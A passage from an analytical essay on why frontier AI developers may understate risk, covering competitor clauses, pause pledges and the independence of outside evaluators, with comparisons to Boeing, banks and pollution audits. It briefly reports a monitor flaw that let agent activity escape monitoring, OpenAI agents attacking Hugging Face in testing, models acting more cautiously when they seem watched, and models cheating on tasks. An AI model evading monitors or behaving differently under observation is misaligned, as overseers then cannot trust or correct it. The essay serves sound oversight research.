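Some rivals exert more pressure than others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released models later, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This argument is less reassuring to a developer worried about another American company, which does more of its own research and is much closer behind.

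Pressure to release quickly can also bias an assessment by shortening the tests. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each week of testing has a 20% chance of revealing it. Testers would have a 17% chance of missing it in eight weeks and a 64% chance of missing it in two. A developer that cuts testing from eight weeks to two will therefore clear many more models that are dangerous, even if every tester is honest and thorough.

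Developers may need more time for testing just when competition leaves them less. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes Anthropic's remark that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Anthropic was still assessing Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, but it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, so a developer in a hurry can still be cautious. That was probably easier because the safeguards were ready. A developer without them would have had to either delay the release or declare the model safe.

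### Clauses that refer to rivals

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

| Developer and version | How rivals enter the framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
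| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if its model can do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if the threatened event would not occur without that particular model |
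| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to other public research and tools |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider rivals when deciding on safeguards. Under Meta's wording, rivals can affect whether a model reaches the capability threshold. If a rival releases an equally capable model, an attack may no longer depend on Meta's model, which could then fall below the threshold without changing.

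OpenAI and Anthropic defend their clauses by arguing that stricter safeguards at one company achieve little if an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. This is the r in the formula, and in some cases they may be right. But to use such a clause properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model has passed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Developers already find it hard to tell whether their own models have passed a threshold and how well their own safeguards work. For a rival's model, they may have only the rival's published claims, which can exaggerate the model's abilities and omit secret safeguards.

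A competitor clause also changes which errors save a developer money. Developers normally save money by underestimating their own model's capabilities, but under the clause they save it by overestimating the rival model's capabilities and underestimating the rival's safeguards.

Suppose developer A's safeguards let through 1% of dangerous requests, and rival B's let through 2%. A cannot see how B monitors and bans its users, so it estimates B's figure at 20%. A then relaxes its own safeguards to 15%, believing it is still more protective than B, as OpenAI's clause requires. In fact, A's rate is now more than seven times B's. If B has a similar clause and measures A correctly at 15%, it may relax to 14%. One mistaken estimate has moved both companies from 1–2% to about 15%, and each believes it has followed its rules. OpenAI's clause also requires it to share information that supports its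 claim, which might let B correct the mistake in time, but only if B is willing to reveal how its safeguards work.

Correct estimates would not remove the problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous, may find it hard to switch, or may gain from using two models together. Accidental harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. If each such model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second roughly doubles the total chance of an escape. Ten successive 5% increases in risk, each of which a developer might call insignificant, would compound to a 63% increase.

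A clause that lets developers relax their safeguards after a competitor's release can also spread the most optimistic developer's error. If five developers make independent, normally distributed errors in judging similar models, the lowest of their five risk estimates will be about 1.2 standard deviations too low on average. The developer with that estimate is likely to release first, with the lightest safeguards. The other four may then use the clause to relax their own, although their higher estimates were, on average, closer to the truth.

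### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic gave rivals more weight in its policy over time. The first version, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with the broader clause in the table. That clause already weakened the policy's implied promise to pause.

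The February 2026 rewrite removed the promise, partly because, as Williams and Freund report, the threat of a pause discouraged unwelcome findings. That reason is sensible, because people report bad news more readily when doing so harms them less. But the company also removed the consequence that made the finding matter to outsiders. A developer that reports a danger honestly and then carries on may be better informed than one that denies it, but it is not necessarily safer.

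In November, Amodei argued more directly from competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. To illustrate the general argument, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post writes that if the transition to advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads it and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone makes the world less safe.

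This reasoning depends on another self-assessment, Anthropic's judgment of how much safer it is than its rivals. OpenAI could use the same estimates with the names swapped and reach the same conclusion about itself. Both companies would then continue development, although at most one of them can be the safer leader.

Critics have objected to the conditional promises as well as the reasoning. In June 2026, Anthropic made another pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches describes it as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations fail. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress,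 far more than America's lead over China allows.

### Calls to slow down together

The heads of the leading companies have nevertheless asked for a slowdown. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown.

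On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit such evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs rival developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

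The chief executives said publicly that the risk was serious, even though this could bring regulation and frighten customers. That is evidence against the view that competing firms will always deny a danger to keep going. But most of what they proposed depended on others doing the same, which supports the view that competition constrains them. They were like two lenient inspection stations that would both prefer to be strict. A joint slowdown might also suit them financially, because each new model costs more than the last.

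Rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Amodei's plan might need the American government to waive antitrust rules. It also quotes Joe Benton, who had just left an Anthropic safety team, as saying that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race". If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, but continuing may mean taking part in enormous harm.

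By early December, the companies had taken separate steps but had not announced a joint limit on their pace. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research runs continued and would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers.

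OpenAI proposed common safety rules on the same day. It had paused some of its own training and shelved a release that autumn after safety problems. A longer Chinese version of the report, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, says that OpenAI's researchers feared cautious companies would lose to reckless ones without common rules, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. OpenAI also offered to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, as a rough guide to their intelligence. Its chief scientist conceded that companies calculate it differently, which makes it a poor way to compare rivals.

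Anthropic's delay is a stronger sign than a statement of support, because the company acted without waiting for others. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The newsletter accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. New models still appeared on 22 September and 9 November. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests the pause might simply fall between two training runs, when Anthropic would have used its computers for something else anyway.

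OpenAI faces the same difficulty as the newsletter. It might be willing to wait six weeks if Anthropic really does, but it cannot see Anthropic's training schedule.

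## Weak measurement from outside

An inspector with access to Anthropic's training records could tell OpenAI whether Anthropic waited six weeks. But OpenAI would have little reason to trust the answer if Anthropic could dismiss the inspector for giving an answer it didn't like. AI developers allow outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, to test their models or review their risk assessments, but few are fully beyond the developer's control.

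Five questions help to show how much an outsider's figure can correct a firm's own.

- Who chooses the assessor? A firm that makes the choice can favour a lenient assessor, or call in a strict one only when it expects a good result.
- Who pays? An assessor may soften its findings to keep a client, as credit rating agencies seem to have done for the issuers who paid them.
- What access does the assessor have?
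- May it publish what it finds, including the parts that the firm dislikes?
- Does anyone have to act on the findings?

A danger that the developer has missed gets corrected only if the assessor finds it, reports it, and somebody acts on the report. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 90% and 20%, the overall chance of correction is 9%. Better access that raised the chance of finding the danger to 90% would bring the overall chance to only 16%, while raising the chance that somebody acts on the report to 80% would bring it to 36%.

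### Boeing's delegates

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing had considered this kind of malfunction when designing the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, explained Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A manufacturer rates how serious each possible failure would be, and a worse rating brings stricter design requirements. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it.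 The rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

Boeing checked its assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor fault that triggered MCAS on the accident flights, so its test pilots never faced the many alarms that those crews did.

According to the final report of the House of Representatives' transport committee (2020), Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not report this result to its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), although some Boeing employees who knew about it were acting on the FAA's behalf.

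American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's staff. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Boeing chose and paid the employees who did this work. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of them said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training for the MAX.

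The four-second assumption is not good evidence of bias. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, so a manufacturer with no stake in the answer might have made them too. One slow reaction by one pilot was also far from conclusive, but it warranted more testing, and the people best placed to demand it worked for Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS, partly because Boeing had not fully updated its documents as the design changed. The panel thought the staff would probably have examined the system more closely if they had known more.

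Even a regulator with the right information may not act on it. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later. Delegation does not usually lead to crashes, and American airlines had one of their safest decades under it, but it let Boeing's assumption through certification without a serious challenge.

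### An audit experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat that is comparable to certifying the MAX again with assessors whom Boeing did not employ. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors. For two years, the researchers put about half of 473 plants under a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The changes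 were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new system, so their skills and equipment were not the main problem.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) and found that developers had carried out 68% of the evaluations internally. Some of the outside evaluators had received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

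Developers also decide whether an outside evaluation takes place. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's promises them "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer with this freedom may invite evaluators when it expects favourable findings rather than when it most needs scrutiny.

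METR, the non-profit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, takes no payment for its evaluations. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also relies on for its research. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some developers' employees, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with them.

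METR's list of its evaluations suggests that it depends heavily on developers for access. It carried out 12 of the 15 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. Developers don't pay METR a fee that they could cut, but they can exclude it from evaluating their next release.

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it does not rely on developers for money. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments evidence about the safety of frontier models, and says that it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. But the institute is not a regulator, and it still needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

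Commercial evaluators may need developers for both income and access. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

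On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make such evaluators independent. One condition was that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with AI developers. Accenture appears to fail this condition, since NPR reports that it already had a deal with a different part of Anthropic to promote companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools. If its evaluators embarrassed Anthropic, Accenture could lose other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract, though this is not evidence that its findings will be lenient.

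Evaluators can also have reasons to exaggerate danger. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening findings about a new model attract media attention, which pressures evaluators to look for them. He also wants a clearer separation between running evaluations and campaigning to make them compulsory. So if an evaluator rates a model as more dangerous than its developer does, the gap could reflect the evaluator's bias as well as the developer's.

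### Four days with Astra

Outsiders have usually tested models through a remote connection shortly before release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit that schedule, but got four days instead. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

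Even with more time to test a finished model, outside evaluators would miss much of its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But OpenAI's agents did carry out that attack during internal testing, when most outside evaluators would have had no access to them.

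Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, a METR staff member worked this way at Anthropic for three weeks, attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting would make the system mislabel where an agent's activity came from, so the activity could escape monitoring. METR thought this flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote test of the model would have been very unlikely to find it.

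### What the embedded evaluators may see and say

Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, but the terms of such arrangements have varied widely. The table compares two early pilots with two later arrangements, drawing on Charnock and colleagues, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

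| Arrangement in 2026 | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 person, 3 weeks | Part of the agent-monitoring system | Report with sensitive details removed |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | 2 people, 3 weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Broad summary of a 61-page report; no right to disclose redactions independently |
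| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 people, ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, with a few exclusions such as customer data | No veto for Anthropic; METR may object publicly to redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training data and records | Two reports; Apollo may explain the limits on its work |

METR's current arrangement at Anthropic is the most open of the four. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to close the gap between what a developer understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. Anthropic usually withholds architectural details of its models from METR, because METR's staff may also work with its rivals. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system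 with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which staff the team speaks to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will publish its discoveries, but its work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four assessors good choices but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September.

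Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would matter in a case like Boeing's. Suppose an employee tells Apollo about an alarming test result that nobody followed up, and Apollo can find no record of the test. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo cannot tell its readers about the test. It can tell them that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, which is more than Boeing's delegates could tell the public.

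Working closely with a developer's staff may also make evaluators more sympathetic to the developer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Yet he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Charnock et al. suggest that an embedded team's colleagues who work outside the developer should periodically review the team's findings. This would help to keep the access without relying entirely on the judgment of people who have grown close to the staff.

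Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks, but according to Clubic it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably who can end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues note that America's nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and its bank regulator keeps a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Those inspectors work for the government and the firms cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

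### 154 findings without a public response

Even an independent evaluator with full access may have little effect if developers can ignore its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how companies and governments responded to outside evaluations. It identified 1,120 findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

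Companies may still have acted on some of those 154 findings. The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. This excludes fixes that a developer kept quiet, perhaps for good reason, since describing a security flaw can help attackers find similar ones. A developer might also have discovered the problem itself, or dealt with it through a broader change that it never linked to the evaluator's report.

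If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 57% of the significant findings, rather than the 14% with a documented response. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, and the pilot at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to find out. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may well have patched them all, but outsiders have only its statement to go on.

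The Belfer Center researchers documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of these cases involved binding action. Other industries have arrangements that require a response to findings without requiring compliance. The NTSB, for example, cannot order the FAA to adopt a recommendation, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each one in writing within 90 days. A similar duty for AI developers would let them reject a finding they thought was wrong, but would make the rejection public.

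### Evaluators' doubts about their own science

A finding that a developer ignores may also be wrong, as evaluators acknowledge. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Systems with many interacting agents have more sources of variation than a single model.

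Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks but varied the supposed user's identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to be an AI developer's employee, models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field does not really know how to solve this. The problem could affect embedded evaluators in particular, since a model might mistake an evaluator working on a company laptop for an employee.

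The volume of evidence also makes outside investigation difficult. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and could not question the model involved. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

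Evaluators still see some value in their results. Mallen believes there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. But uncertain methods make it easier for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the test was unrealistic, which will often be partly true. The developer can make the same objection to a reassuring result, but has less reason to do so.

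### Proposals for auditing

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed proposal for stronger outside scrutiny. They want auditors to use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and to examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally and how it makes decisions. Several of these researchers work for evaluators, which would probably gain business from such a system.

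They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They propose the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

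To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They want standard terms of engagement so that a developer cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They also urge others to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but have not settled on one. To keep auditors honest, they propose an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

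These measures mostly concern how auditors work and who backs them, while Charnock and colleagues say more about what should happen after a finding. They recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that the developer make a named senior employee accountable for its response. The developer would publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the system matures, they would go to a government body if that failed. Under such a system, the Belfer researchers could have counted refusals and unfinished repairs separately from cases where a developer said nothing.

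### The law in December 2026

The leading American developers have promised more outside scrutiny than the law requires. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and each company can choose its own auditor. OpenAI presented its agreements with the four assessors as support for this commitment, so the accord may already have had some effect.

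California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help developers and regulators find an auditor and can make complaints about auditors easier to trace, but it does not by itself oblige a developer to hire one.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied with the law, or to investigate very large-scale risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. A developer therefore cannot choose these assessors or send them away. However, the Commission has to compete with developers to hire people with the skills to use that access.

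Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. NPR reported shortly after the White House accord that no law required third-party evaluations. That is broadly true of tests for dangerous capabilities, but an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework, but need not run new tests of the developer's models. The developer will hire the auditor itself, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.

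## How the conditions combine, and whether the comparison fits AI developers

An industry can have one of the four conditions without the others. The table grades seven industries as they were during the events described earlier, and frontier AI as it was in December 2026. "High" always means the condition was strong, so bias was more likely to last.

| Industry | Hard for outsiders to check | Rare outcomes, little feedback | Competitive pressure | Weak outside measurement |
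|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit models | High: thousands of parameters, plus staff's private impressions | Medium: defaults take years to form a pattern | Medium: a lower risk estimate lets a bank offer a cheaper loan | Medium: supervisors approved the models but saw one portfolio at a time |
| Bank trading books | Medium: outsiders see the total but not every modelling choice | Low: every trading day brings a new result | Unclear: researchers linked the bias to scarce capital, not to rivals | Medium: regulators count breaches, but a year's count misses many bad models |
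| Structured-debt ratings | High: agencies' overrides left no public record | High: most losses arrived together in one crisis | High: issuers could go to another agency | High: the second opinion came from a rival that issuers also paid |
| Vehicle inspection | Low: anyone with the equipment can repeat the test | Medium: nobody can trace smog to one garage | High: drivers leave after a failed test | Medium: the state licenses garages but leaves the testing to them |
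| Space Shuttle | High: estimates for one engine differed a thousandfold | High: 24 flights came before the first loss | Low: NASA had few rivals, though it had a budget to protect | High: NASA judged its own vehicle |
| Nuclear power (TEPCO) | Medium: the tsunami forecast relied on disputed science | High: 40 quiet years revealed little about large waves | Low: TEPCO had few competitors in its region | High: the regulator got the key figure four days before the flood |
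| Aircraft certification (737 MAX) | High: the regulator's staff did not know enough about MCAS | Medium: crashes are rare, but a large fleet soon exposes a bad fault | High: Boeing was competing with Airbus | High: Boeing's own employees did most of the certification work |
| Frontier AI | High: developers have to infer a model's abilities from tests | High: there is no catastrophe to count, and each model lasts only months | High: the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart | High: most outside evaluators need the developer's invitation |

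These grades are judgments, and knowing that an industry failed can lead to harsher grades. Someone else could reasonably grade many of the conditions one step higher or lower. For example, METR's team at Anthropic has enough freedom that "Medium" would be a fair grade for outside measurement there.

No single condition seems to be necessary for bias. Garages became lenient even though their tests are simple, and NASA's managers had few rivals when they put the Shuttle's risk at 1 in 100,000. Bank trading books have the mildest grades, and their risk figures were accurate on average over twelve years, though they understated risk mainly during a crisis. Only structured-debt ratings have the same four high grades as frontier AI, and one match is not much to base a prediction on. The case for expecting bias at AI developers therefore depends more on how the conditions work together than on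 that match.

### Gain, detection and penalty

Suppose a firm knowingly understates a risk. It gains G, perhaps from lower costs or an earlier release. With probability d, somebody finds out, and the firm then pays a penalty F in fines, lost business or damaged reputation. Understating the risk pays when:

G > d × F

Competition raises G, because a firm that reports a low risk keeps business that a rival would otherwise take. The other three conditions lower d by blocking three ways that an understated risk can be discovered. Complexity keeps outsiders from examining the method, the rarity of disasters keeps events from contradicting the estimate, and weak outside measurement keeps anyone else from measuring the same risk.

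If examining a firm's method, observing disasters and measuring the risk from outside each independently have a 50% chance of exposing the firm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the method becomes so complex that examining it works only 5% of the time, the overall chance is still 76%. If disasters are also so rare that observing them works only 5% of the time, it falls to 55%. If outside measurement drops to 5% as well, it falls to 14%. The last loss lowers the chance the most, because one working check can make up for much of what the others miss.

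In practice, the three routes overlap. An outsider who cannot understand a firm's method will probably also struggle to measure the risk independently, so the chance of detection may fall faster than this. Opacity can also reduce the penalty. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI developers' safety work, argues that the lack of transparency at many developers makes it hard to establish who is liable when harm occurs.

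### A trading desk and an AI developer

The capital requirement for the trading portfolio described earlier falls by $44 million if the bank's staff assume a calmer market. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, the lower estimate saves $4.4 million a year. But it also gives the bank an 87% chance of leaving the green zone within a year. If leaving would cost $10 million in extra capital charges, staff time and lost trust, the expected penalty is $8.7 million, about twice the gain, so the bank does better to report honestly.

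In a crisis, capital might cost 25% a year. The gain from understating the risk would then rise to $11 million, enough to make it profitable. This fits the evidence that banks under-reported risk mainly in 2007–2009.

Suppose a developer has to decide whether a new model has a catastrophic capability. If it decides the model does not, it can release the model three months earlier, which is worth $500 million. There is a 2% chance that anyone will show the decision was wrong, and the penalty would be $5 billion. The expected penalty is $100 million, a fifth of the gain. The $5 billion penalty is 500 times the trading desk's, but it deters much less because detection is so unlikely.

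To remove the developer's incentive, a regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to 10% or the penalty to $25 billion. Higher penalties eventually stop working, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that.

### Bias that needs no calculation

The inequality describes a firm that knows the true risk and chooses to report a lower one. Someone engaged in motivated reasoning does not knowingly understate the risk, so even a very large penalty has little effect.

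A better chance of detection still helps when people sincerely believe their own low estimate, because a second measurement can change their minds. The four conditions favour this sincere bias as well as deliberate understatement. Competition strengthens the wish for a low estimate, complexity offers many defensible ways to reach one, and neither experience nor an outsider corrects it. Risk is therefore understated in both cases, but the inequality is a poor guide to the size of the error.

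It also treats a firm as one person. The manager who earns a bonus for an early release may have left by the time any harm appears, so the penalty the manager expects is smaller than the firm's. Even if no assessor responds to incentives, developers whose assessors happen to be optimistic will tend to release sooner and grow faster.

### Objections to the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, reports that critics often reject nuclear-inspired proposals for AI because the technologies differ. Technical differences matter less for a comparison of who judges a risk and what they gain from their conclusion, but that comparison has its own problems.

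Most of the industries in the table were included because something went wrong in them. Suppose 50 industries have all four conditions and five of them fail badly. Someone who studied only those five would find all four conditions in each and might conclude that the conditions usually lead to failure, even though 90% of the industries with them did not fail badly.

This is a serious problem for the Shuttle, Fukushima and 737 MAX cases, which cannot show how often such conditions lead to disaster. It is less serious for studies that compare firms or periods within one industry, such as those of German banks and Chilean inspection stations. Those comparisons would be informative even if the researchers had picked the industry because they expected to find bias, though the results might then overstate how common bias is in other industries.

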